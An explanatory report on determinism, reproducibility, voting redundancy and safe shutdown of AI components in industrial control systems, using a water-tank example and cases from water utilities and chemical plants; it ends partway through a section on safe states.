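# Determinism, reproducibility and safe shutdown of AI components in critical infrastructure

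## Industrial control systems and where AI is used in them

Engineers look for determinism, reproducibility and safe shutdown in automatic equipment whose failure can hurt people. Operators of waterworks, power grids, chemical plants and transport systems are now adding machine learning to that equipment. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology of an office. An AI component is a machine-learning model and the software that runs it, used as part of a larger system.

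### A tank, a valve and a trip

A drinking-water tank on a hill above a town illustrates how industrial control works. Suppose the tank is 5 metres deep. Water enters through a motorised inlet valve and flows out to the town below. The utility wants to keep the level near 3 metres, because an empty tank would leave the taps dry and an overfull one would flood the road beneath it. A sensor measures the level, and a controller in a cabinet beside the tank moves the valve. An operator watches the level on a screen in a control room some kilometres away. A separate overflow trip, with its own float switch and shut-off valve, stops the inflow if the water reaches 4.5 metres.

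The sensor, the controller and the inlet valve form a control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how such a loop works in its 2023 guide to OT security. The sensor sends its measurement to the controller, which compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and calculates a command. The actuator, here the valve's motor, carries out the command. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats, every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

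Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a common way to calculate the command, adds three terms. The first is proportional to the present error (the setpoint minus the measurement), the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. If the level is 2.8 metres and the engineer has chosen a proportional gain of 100 percentage points per metre, the present error of 0.2 metres opens the valve by 20 points. The accumulated term opens it further for as long as the level stays low. Because the controller stores this running total, the same reading can produce different commands on different days, even without AI.

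The controller in the cabinet is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores the engineers' instructions for logic, timing, counting and PID control. The control room has a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, whose central server gathers readings from scattered sites, displays them, and sends the operator's commands back. The operator might raise the setpoint to 3.5 metres before a hot weekend and leave the valve to the PLC. A distributed control system (DCS) does similar supervisory work on a single large site, such as a refinery. NIST notes that loops can also be nested, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of another.

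The overflow trip is a safety instrumented system. Such a system uses sensors, logic and final devices such as valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. In a safe state, the hazard is absent or held at an acceptable level. Designers often keep the system independent of the ordinary controls, so that a PLC fault that leaves the inlet valve open does not also disable the trip. Historically the separation was physical and complete, but some newer products let the safety and control systems exchange data.

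Engineers commonly arrange this equipment in layers using the Purdue model. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries matched AI uses to those layers.

| Level | Equipment | At the water tank | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
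| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, inlet valve | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
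| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning and purchasing | Workflow tools, analysis of exported plant data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA, while language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5.

### Functional safety and its four grades

Functional safety concerns protection that has to act, such as the tank's overflow trip, rather than passive protection, such as a concrete channel that carries spilled water away from the road. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standard on the subject, IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for engineering students in Norway, narrows the definition to active systems that respond to hazardous situations, but adds that ordinary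 control functions also count where safety depends on them continuously, as in much railway signalling.

A safety function is an action that brings a process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. Its specification states what must happen and how dependably it must happen. As an example of the first part, IEC (2022) describes a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

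A system can be undependable in two ways. Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, contrasts random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, with systematic faults, which come from errors in specification or design. If the tank's float switch corrodes and sticks, the failure is random, and a second switch protects against it. If an engineer has set the trip at 5.4 metres in a tank 5 metres deep, the failure is systematic. The switch will fail to trip every time the tank overfills, and a second switch at the same height will not help.

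Systematic faults account for a substantial share of control system failures. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced the primary cause to specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. In about two thirds of the incidents, therefore, the primary cause was present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and drawn from chemical plants and machinery, so the percentages are imprecise, but they would have to be badly wrong for specification not to matter. A trained model's mistakes are also mostly systematic, because the model does not wear out and an input that causes an error in one copy will usually cause one in another.

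IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. The measure depends on how often the process calls on the function. For a function with less than one demand a year on average, it is the probability of failure on demand. For one that works more often or continuously, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives these ranges, each of which includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one:

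| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The SIL 2 row means that a rarely used safety function may fail, on average, at most about once in every 100 demands, or times the process needs it. The range extends down to one failure in 1,000 demands. Lundteigen uses a value in that range, 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands. The accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure. If the tank's ordinary controls let the water rise to the trip level once every two years, a trip with this failure probability would allow an overflow about once in 400 years.

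A SIL applies to a single safety function, not to a whole plant or product. Higher SILs require a lower probability of failure and also set stricter rules for hardware, software and working procedures, because reliability calculations rest on uncertain data and leave out some kinds of failure. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends systematic checking of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but makes no such recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

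### Kinds of AI model

An engineer writes the rules in a conventional PLC program. A machine-learning model instead gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit recorded data or score well in a simulation. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs, usually with the parameters fixed. A neural network is a type of model that passes its inputs through layers of small calculations. Each calculation is a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear step, and training sets the weights.

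A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network, trained mainly on text, that generates a reply to a written prompt. Engineers usually build some randomness into how it generates replies, as CISA points out, so the same prompt can produce different replies. An AI agent is software that uses one or more models, often with an LLM at its centre, to make decisions and take actions on its own. Process-control vendors also use "agent" for a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score), so "AI agents" running a gas plant may not involve a language model.

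Much of the AI now used in plants relies on conventional methods. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) lists random forests and nearest-neighbour methods among the models of K-water, South Korea's state water company. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour method looks up the past situations most like the present one.

### Four degrees of authority

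For public safety, the type of AI model matters less than what its output can affect. An AI component may advise a person, choose setpoints, command equipment directly, or perform a safety function.

An advisory component at the tank might forecast that the level will fall below 2 metres by morning and warn the operator on screen, but the valve moves only if the operator acts. *Gimhae City implements AI-powered smart water management* (2025) describes a system of this kind on the water network of Gimhae, South Korea. The system analyses flow, pressure and quality readings, checks night-time flow patterns for leaks, and alerts a manager when it detects an anomaly. K-water uses vibration sensors in a similar way to warn of misaligned shafts and worn bearings in its pumps.

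Language models have mostly been used for support work. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing prepared with a working group of equipment suppliers under the International Society of Automation, reported in April 2025 that many utilities were exploring LLM assistants for customer service and internal engineering support. The briefing accepts generative AI in high-consequence control systems only where a person makes the final decision on each action.

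When an AI component chooses setpoints, it makes a decision that an operator would otherwise make, such as that a tank should stand at 3.5 metres, and the PLC works the valve to reach that level. Chemical dosing in waterworks is the clearest current case, since a model can select a dose rate and leave an ordinary controller to hold the pump to it. In May 2025, the Wolpyeong plant in Daejeon, South Korea, began full operation of an AI-based system for injecting coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle (Asia Business Daily, *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*).

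K-water has deployed AI most widely, in 43 treatment plants. In the dosing sequence Shin describes, the software sorts incoming water into one of ten classes by turbidity, temperature, acidity and conductivity, and a regression model then predicts the dose. Operators working from laboratory tests used to need more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. The company says its AI functions together save about $6.8 million a year. Its plant at Hwaseong, where the pilot ran, treats up to 260,000 cubic metres a day and is in full operation, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government.

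One of K-water's models closely resembles the example of the tank on the hill. It uses the plant's inflow and outflow and the water level in the clearwell, the tank that holds treated water. From these it predicts the coming level and outputs inlet valve openings. A valve opening is a command to equipment rather than a target for a controller. Shin does not state whether a PLC checks or alters the value before it reaches the valve, so this use may belong with direct command.

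The best-documented case of direct command is a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Neither the DCS nor the plant's more advanced automatic controls could manage two of the column's valves well, and operators had worked them by hand. A reinforcement-learning model from the automation company Yokogawa ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022 and then for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the model, and described this as a world first for direct control by reinforcement learning. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the model has since become routine equipment and has cut steam use by 40%. During the 35-day run, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Plant staff say they can stop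 it and return to normal DCS operation, and that the plant's safety instrumentation remains in place.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several reinforcement-learning agents directly control the unit that strips acid gases from raw natural gas, while the plant's existing safety functions remain available. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and 10% to 15% less amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases. Evaluation was still under way, and the figures for both sites come from the seller.

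There is less evidence of how AI is used beyond these plants. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial control systems, and does not name any sites.

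In the tank example, an AI component performing a safety function would replace the float switch and its logic. It would decide when the water level was dangerous and shut off the inflow. None of the operators and vendors above reports using a model for a safety function like this. The closest example is the entry in CISA's table for small models in local controllers that help maintain a known safe state, but CISA names no plant that uses them. This absence is unsurprising, since Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting AI in safety functions.

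Safety engineers and regulators require AI components in such systems to behave repeatably, so that engineers can present the same input and internal state again, get the same output, and check it. They also require that operators be able to stop a component from influencing the process, whether or not its software keeps running, without creating a hazard or disrupting the service.

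## What determinism means and why safety engineers ask for it

Engineers and officials usually call this repeatability "determinism", but they use the word loosely. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note, lists "the need for deterministic behavior" among the sector's stringent requirements but does not define it. A supplier could take the phrase to mean that a controller must give the same output for the same input, respond on time, let investigators rerun its decisions, stay within known limits, or be correct. A component can have any one of these properties without the other four.

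### Five properties

Each example in the table has the property named in its row and lacks at least one of the others.

| Property | Meaning | Example at the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The component gives one and the same output for a given input and internal state | A trip set at 5.4 metres in a 5-metre tank gives the same answer every time, and it is the wrong one |
| Bounded response time | The output arrives by a guaranteed latest moment | A controller picks a valve opening at random, always within 10 milliseconds |
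| Reproducible | Engineers can run the component again later, perhaps on another machine, with the same result | A forecasting program uses random numbers but records them, so engineers can repeat last year's forecast exactly |
| Predictable | Engineers can bound the outputs in advance, including for inputs they never tested | A controller picks openings at random, but a mechanical stop keeps the valve from opening beyond 60% |
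| Correct | The output meets the specification | A program works out the right valve opening an hour after the tank has run dry |

The last example counts as correct only if the specification covers the value of the output and not its arrival time.

Determinism on one machine does not guarantee reproducibility on another. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that developers can, with care, make neural network training repeatable on one platform and one software release, but that a different processor or a later release may not yield the same result to the last digit. A utility that replaces a failed computer beside the tank with a newer one could have the same problem.

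Determinism does not make a system predictable. In the lecture *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* (2016), Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates this with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's equations. They allow exactly one future for each starting point, but even a tiny error in the starting point grows until a forecast is worthless. A trained neural network is hard to predict for a different reason. Engineers can calculate its output for any given input, but without further analysis they cannot say what it will do across all untested inputs.

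An AI agent can be consistent without being correct. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run agents on the same task several times and score the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

### A property of descriptions, not of equipment

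Edward Lee argues in *Determinism* (2021) that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems. A model here is any formal description, such as an equation, a circuit diagram or a program, and not a trained network in particular. The tank's pump never runs exactly the same way twice, because its bearings warm up and the supply voltage drifts. An engineer therefore gains little by asking whether the pump is deterministic, but can usefully ask whether its control program defines exactly one command for each combination of starting state and input. Even Newton's laws sometimes allow more than one outcome, for example when two billiard balls of different masses strike a third from opposite sides at the same instant.

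Whether a component is deterministic depends on what the engineer counts as its input and output. In *On Determinism*, Edwards expresses the condition as a function, output = d(s, i), where s is the specification and i is the input. The builder's choices and the surroundings, such as the make of chip or the temperature of the cabinet, may affect how much power the computer draws or how warm it gets, but they must not affect the output. If the engineer counts when the output arrives as part of the output, most ordinary programs are no longer deterministic, because a faster or busier processor changes the arrival time.

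According to Edward Lee's *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), any deviation from a deterministic description of a system is a fault. If the description permits many behaviours, testers have much less basis for calling any of them a fault. Lee's example is Toyota's engine software, which investigators examined after reports of cars accelerating unintentionally. Parts of the program that ran at the same time shared variables without protection, so the same inputs could lead to too many behaviours to test, all of which counted as correct. The investigators found no conclusive evidence that the software had caused any of the incidents, but they severely criticised its design.

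The practical question for an AI component is whether its builders can make hardware and software that match a deterministic description with high probability. The match can be very close. Digital chips perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years without error, even though the electrons inside them move at random.

### Five hard cases

A controller with memory can respond differently to the same reading and still be deterministic. Suppose the tank's PID controller reads 2.8 metres on Monday and again on Thursday. The present error contributes 20 percentage points of valve opening both times, but the accumulated error contributes 5 points on Monday and 30 on Thursday, after two days of low water. The commands are therefore 25% and 50%. This fits the definition of determinism because the accumulated error is part of the internal state, and the definition covers input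 and state together. A tester who recorded only the readings would wrongly report that the controller behaved at random. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) gives the simpler example of a light button, where the effect of a press depends on whether the lamp is already on.

A network with frozen (fixed) weights is deterministic too. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, concludes from this that such a network is systematically right or systematically wrong on each input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks break the assumption of determinism behind DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, because their behaviour does not follow directly from written requirements. Pai is referring to the step from input to output, which is the same each time in a frozen network,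 while *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* is referring to the step from requirement to weights, where no engineer can trace a given weight to a given requirement. That lack of traceability is a serious problem, but it concerns correctness and predictability rather than determinism. Pai's statement applies to the network as a mathematical function, which the computer running it may match imperfectly.

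An LLM that samples its words combines a deterministic part with a random one. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then uses a random number to pick one. Computers normally produce these numbers from a formula and a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. If the engineer treats the seed as an input, the sampling is deterministic in principle, and recording the seed helps an investigator repeat it. The operator, who sees only the question and the answer, can still get different answers to the same question. Answers can vary even without sampling, and Rabanser and colleagues name rounding and server load among the causes.

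Some writers also use "non-determinism" for changes that don't involve chance. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks other software for errors, applies the term to LLMs whose answers change after a supplier's update or a small rewording of the question. But an updated model is a different component, and a model that reacts strongly to rewording may be deterministic and still unpredictable.

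Randomised algorithms come in two kinds. Some make random choices but always return the same answer for the same input. A sorting program, for example, may pick its starting item at random and still return the same sorted list every time. Edwards's definition allows this because the random choices affect only the running time, not the output. Other randomised algorithms return answers that vary within guaranteed limits. A planner for the tank might try random pumping schedules for ten seconds and return the best one it finds, always keeping the valve between 20% and 60% open. That planner is not deterministic, but it is predictable and finishes on time. For protecting the road below the tank, it may well be preferable to a deterministic network whose outputs nobody has bounded.

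A controller that keeps learning in service can be deterministic and still be hard to test and investigate. Its weights are part of its internal state, so it may well give the same output for the same input and the same state. But each new batch of data changes the weights, and the state that engineers tested may never return. To rerun one decision, an investigator would need a saved copy of the weights from that moment, or every observation since commissioning in the right order. The PID controller's state also changes, but it is a single number, so engineers can restrict it to a range and test the whole range, which they cannot do with thousands of weights. Determinism therefore helps a tester only if the component's state stays within the range that the tests covered.

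### The argument from testing

The main case for determinism rests on how engineers justify a claim that a component is safe:

1. Engineers support the claim by testing and analysing one version of the component.
2. Their evidence applies to the component in service only if it behaves there as it did under test.
3. If one input can produce several outputs, a passed test shows only that an acceptable output is possible.
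4. Engineers therefore need a component that repeats its behaviour, or else evidence about the whole spread of its outputs.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how engineers of conventional systems aim for a near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work, and use tests to add to the confidence this understanding gives. Testing alone would take impossibly long to confirm the lowest failure rates.

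Aircraft makers try hard to keep the system in operation the same as the one they tested. Edward Lee reports that companies such as Boeing and Airbus stockpile enough microprocessors to last an aircraft's whole production run, perhaps 50 years. A newer processor would execute the flight-control program correctly but with different timing, so the manufacturer would have to repeat an expensive certification.

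A single test is weak evidence of safety when a component's outputs vary. Suppose a component gives a dangerous answer to a certain input once in 1,000 runs. It will pass a single test on that input 99.9% of the time and 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time. If it met similar conditions at the tank and made one decision a minute, it would give more than one dangerous answer a day on average.

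Varying outputs also make repairs hard to check. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a test of an AI agent may pass in one run and fail in the next with no changes, and developers may be unable to tell a real defect from random variation in sampling. If the test passes after a repair, they may not know whether the repair worked or the result was chance. *ESBMC* extends the point to the tools engineers use to check software, where a certificate of correctness means little unless the tool can reproduce it on demand.

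The argument is sound within its limits. Its conclusion allows a component whose behaviour varies, provided somebody has measured the variation.

### Replay after an incident

Suppose a tank overflows, and the log shows that the AI component had ordered the inlet valve 80% open. To find out why, an investigator would rerun the component on the recorded inputs with one suspect level reading corrected, and see whether it orders a smaller opening. If the component's output varies from run to run for the same inputs, a smaller opening could be due to the correction or to chance.

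Bloomfield and Rushby treat logging as a function that may itself be critical, because investigators depend on it after a failure. They cite Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, whose failures were hard to prove.

Exact replay requires holding more than the inputs constant. *MasterControl Seventeen Every Time* (2026) lists the conditions for a data-analysis system in which a language model interprets a user's request and conventional programs then carry it out. Engineers must keep the same data, permissions, definitions of terms, selection rules, program versions, conventions for rounding and ordering, and output format. The proof goes through the calculation step by step. If every step receives the same values and applies the same function, every result is the same, including the last. This guarantee starts only after the language model has interpreted the request, so if the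 model misunderstood the user, the system will repeat the same answer to the wrong question.

### Voting between redundant channels

Plants often install critical equipment in triplicate, with a voter that acts on any answer shared by at least two of the three channels. Suppose the tank had three overflow trips, each of which failed independently on 1% of demands. The arrangement would fail only if at least two trips failed on the same demand. If p is the failure probability of one trip, the probability of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0003, which is less than a thirtieth of the failure probability of a single trip.

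The voter works only if healthy channels agree. Poledna, Burns and colleagues (2000), in *Replica Determinism and Flexible Scheduling in Hard Real-Time Dependable Systems*, call this condition replica determinism. Copies without faults must deliver identical outputs in an identical order within a specified time, so that a simple bit-by-bit comparison exposes a faulty copy. Healthy copies can break the condition for ordinary reasons. Two sensors on the same vessel may read 100 °C and 99.99 °C, or one processor may have an extra job to finish and so handle two tasks in the opposite order from its twin. Poledna and colleagues warn that one processor might then decide to shut a plant down while the other decides to continue, and a voter could not resolve the conflict without detailed knowledge of the plant. To prevent this, designers make the channels agree on the readings and give them consistent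 messages.

Rounding can also make two correct programs reach different decisions. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that no one can guarantee that separately written programs will make consistent decisions when they compare numbers of limited precision. At the tank, one program might calculate a level of 4.4999 metres and another 4.5001. Both figures are accurate enough for any practical purpose, but only the second reaches the 4.5-metre trip.

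When a system compares the outputs of two programs, its designers often allow small differences and choose a safe response to larger ones. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two such systems. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps (movable surfaces on the wings) and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for a set time. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. A component that chose its outputs at random from a wide range could trigger such a disconnection, or stop the trains, when there was no fault.

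### Operators and deadlines

Operators need to foresee roughly what an automatic controller will do so that they can recognise a malfunction and step in. At Yokkaichi, the AI's valve movements surprised the operators, and a guarantee that it would always make the same moves in the same circumstances would not have helped them much.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents may fail equally often, but users can learn to work around the failures only if they always occur on the same kinds of task and not at random. They define predictability as an agent's ability to indicate when it is likely to fail, which is narrower than bounds on its output but helps the same person. In their tests of 15 language models, the agents' stated confidence matched their success rates better in recent models. On one of the two sets of tasks, however, the agents had not become noticeably better at telling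 their successes from their failures.

Control loops must also act on time. A correct valve command is useless if it arrives after the tank has overflowed, and the pressure-relief valve in IEC's example has 2 seconds to open. Edward Lee traces much of the trouble with timing to programming languages. C, the language engineers most often use for such systems, cannot express when something should happen, so timing depends on the machine. Engineers usually compensate by installing far more computing power than the average case needs. This is difficult with LLM agents, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computation an agent used for the same task varied widely between runs.

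A system can meet every deadline and still be nondeterministic. Lee imagines one task that switches a motor on within 21 milliseconds and another that switches it off within 42. Both can finish on time in either order, but the motor is left running only if the switch-on task finishes last.

### Objections to the demand

Safety engineers already accept random failure, but this does not automatically justify accepting an AI component that errs at random. The SIL tables express failure as a probability mainly with hardware in mind. Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately set no failure-rate targets for software. They require more rigorous development instead, because a software error is either present or absent.

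Pai shows that a frozen network can still have a failure probability, because chance determines which inputs it receives. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. If a dosing network misjudged only very cold, very cloudy water, and such water made up 0.2% of readings, its failure probability would be 0.002 per reading, even with no randomness in the network. In Pai's example, a network that detects No Entry signs for taxiing aircraft is allowed 0.0002 failures per flight. For a component that samples, engineers would multiply each input's probability by the chance that the component gets that input wrong, which is always zero or one in Pai's calculation.

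Randomness does not rule out a safety case, but building one takes more work because engineers must run each test many times and show that the measured spread of results stays the same in service. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) supports the general point that engineers can draw valid conclusions about a system from either a deterministic or a probabilistic model.

Determinism guarantees the same output for identical inputs, but real sensor inputs almost never repeat exactly. Ten sensors with 1,000 distinguishable readings each allow 10³⁰ combinations, so a plant may run for decades without the same combination occurring twice. The guarantee therefore has almost no value in live operation, where it matters far more that similar readings lead to similar commands. It is still useful in the laboratory and after an incident, because engineers can replay recorded inputs exactly,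 as often as they like.

Determinism can even look harmful, since identical copies make the same error on the same input. If all 43 of K-water's automated plants used one frozen model, a type of water that caused an error in one plant would cause it in all of them. Three copies in a voting arrangement would all output the same wrong dose, so the failure probability would stay at p. Even in a single plant, the errors could cluster. The 0.2% of readings in the dosing example amount to about 17 hours a year, which might all fall in one winter storm.

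Randomness is a poor fix for this. If a network has not learned to handle a type of water, sampling will vary its wrong answers without necessarily producing a right one. Engineers have instead tried diversity, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification and a voter compares their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s with 27 programs, written by students at two universities, that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Across one million test cases, 23 of the programs succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed on the same input.

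The programmers were students, most with only a few months' work experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to industry. The experiment still refutes the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the question is topical again because LLMs have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Versions from one LLM, or networks trained on the same records, may share even more errors than the students' programs did.

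A deterministic system can be reliably wrong, as the trip at 5.4 metres is, but determinism makes the error easier to find and remove. An engineer who fills the tank once will see the trip fail, can lower the switch, and can fill the tank again to confirm the repair. If the trip failed on only one filling in 1,000, the engineer would probably not see it fail.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that removing variation from a language model does not always improve it, because the model represents a range of plausible answers and a single fixed answer hides that range. This argument has some merit for advisory uses. An operator planning for a hot weekend may learn more from twenty different demand forecasts than from one. The software can still make the forecasts repeatable by generating them from recorded seeds, so that the operator sees the same twenty each time. The argument is weaker for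 direct control, because a valve can take only one command at a time.

### What each reason calls for

All five reasons remain valid despite these objections, but only two are reasons to ask for determinism in the strict sense, and a substitute is acceptable in both cases.

| Reason | Property it calls for | What engineers might accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test evidence should apply in service | Deterministic, with a fixed version and a tested range of internal states | A measured and stable spread of outputs for each input |
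| Investigators should be able to replay an incident | Reproducible | A full log of inputs and outputs, which shows what happened but not always why |
| A voter should be able to compare channels | Deterministic across all channels, with agreed inputs | A vote that allows a tolerance or takes the middle value |
| Operators should be able to anticipate the component | Predictable | Enough time for a person to check each recommendation |
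| Control loops need answers on time | Bounded response time | A safe default command whenever an answer is late |

How much each row matters depends on what the component is allowed to do. For a leak detector that only alerts a manager, a log and someone who reads it carefully may be enough. For a component that controls the inlet valve directly, the response time and the limits on its output matter more than whether it would choose 41% or 43% on a second run.

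Engineers can also apply the strict requirement to another part of the system instead. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand a machine-learning component almost completely, so they favour surrounding it with simpler guards whose safety depends on few or no assumptions about the component. The safety analysis then assumes that the AI component can produce any output. Edward Lee notes that this can make a proof easier, because a description that permits many behaviours is often much smaller than one that specifies each of them, and software can check it in full. At the tank, engineers would have to show that a conventional limiter keeps the water below 4.5 metres whatever command it receives. The limiter would have to be deterministic, prompt and correct, but the AI component could vary from run to run without putting the road at risk.

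## Safe states and what it means to switch an AI component off

Even with such a limiter, the utility will sometimes want to switch the AI component off because it performs badly, needs repair or puzzles the operators. "Switching off" can mean at least four things, which have very different effects on the tank.

### Four acts called shutdown

Suppose the AI component controls the inlet valve directly and starts opening and closing it every few minutes for no apparent reason.

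| Act | At the water tank | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the output | The PLC discards a command that looks wrong | The AI component keeps its authority, so its next command may take effect |
| Removing the authority | A selector in the PLC connects the valve to the ordinary PID controller | The AI software still runs, and engineers can see what it would have done |
| Stopping the software | A technician ends the program or cuts power to its computer | The PLC still moves the valve, by whatever rule it has for missing commands |
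| Stopping the plant | The inlet valve closes | The town still draws water |

Disabling an AI component means removing its influence on the process, and only the selector in the PLC does exactly that. If the component only advises an operator, ignoring its advice completely has the same effect.

Stopping the software first can be the worst choice. If the PLC holds the last command it received, and that command was 80% open, the valve stays 80% open until the overflow trip acts. If the PLC reads a missing command as zero, the valve closes and the tank slowly empties. A technician should therefore remove the software's authority to command the valve before stopping the software.

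Machinery also has more than one kind of stop. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, lists the three defined in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it but leaves the power on.

An AI component's authority can also be removed in part. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, off the state's freeways. The order did not cover city streets. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

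### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have three terms for how a system behaves after a fault, but have not always used them consistently. Some authors call a car fail-operational if it can do just enough to reach a stop, while others require it to carry on as normal. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, proposed definitions that distinguish these cases and added a fourth term for a system that cannot stay safe.

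| Term | After the fault, the system | At the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Provides its function in full, safely | A second controller holds the level at 3 metres as before |
| Fail-degraded | Provides its function less well, but safely | An operator keeps the level between 2 and 4 metres by hand |
| Fail-safe | Gives up its function and goes to a defined safe condition | The overflow trip closes the inlet and keeps it closed |
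| Fail-unsafe | Cannot maintain a safe state | The inlet valve sticks open and the trip fails as well |

In their notation, f is the combination of faults present, and o(f) is 1 if the system is safe and still provides its function, 0 if it is safe but does not, and −1 if it is unsafe. When o(f) is 1, the system is fail-operational if it performs at or above the nominal level and fail-degraded if it performs below that level. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) draws the same distinctions for industrial systems.

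A system is "fail-safe" only with respect to a particular combination of faults. Twenty possible faults can combine in more than a million ways, so a supplier who calls a controller "fail-safe" without listing the faults has promised very little.

The term also depends on where the engineer draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. If one motor fails and goes slack, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the force required, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive safely. Similarly, an AI component that stops producing output after a fault may be fail-safe by itself, but what happens to the tank depends on the equipment around it. Stolte and colleagues point out that silence is also a signal, because a system designed to receive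 continuous output will react when the output stops.

These definitions assume that the designers specified the system adequately and accounted for its technical limits. A model that misjudges unfamiliar water has no fault in this sense, because its hardware and software are working as they did under test. A fail-safe response to a broken sensor or a crashed program therefore does not protect against the model's mistakes.

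### Processes that can stop and processes that cannot

A gas burner under a boiler has a simple safe state, with the fuel valve closed and the flame out. A spring can close the valve when the power fails, so the burner is safe even if its controller fails too. The main danger comes at restart, when unburnt gas may have collected in the chamber, so fans have to clear it before anyone relights the flame.

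A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, so shutting it down does not make it safe to switch off whatever controls the cooling. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power and after several hours about 1%. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and 30 several hours later. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down as designed after an earthquake. A tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

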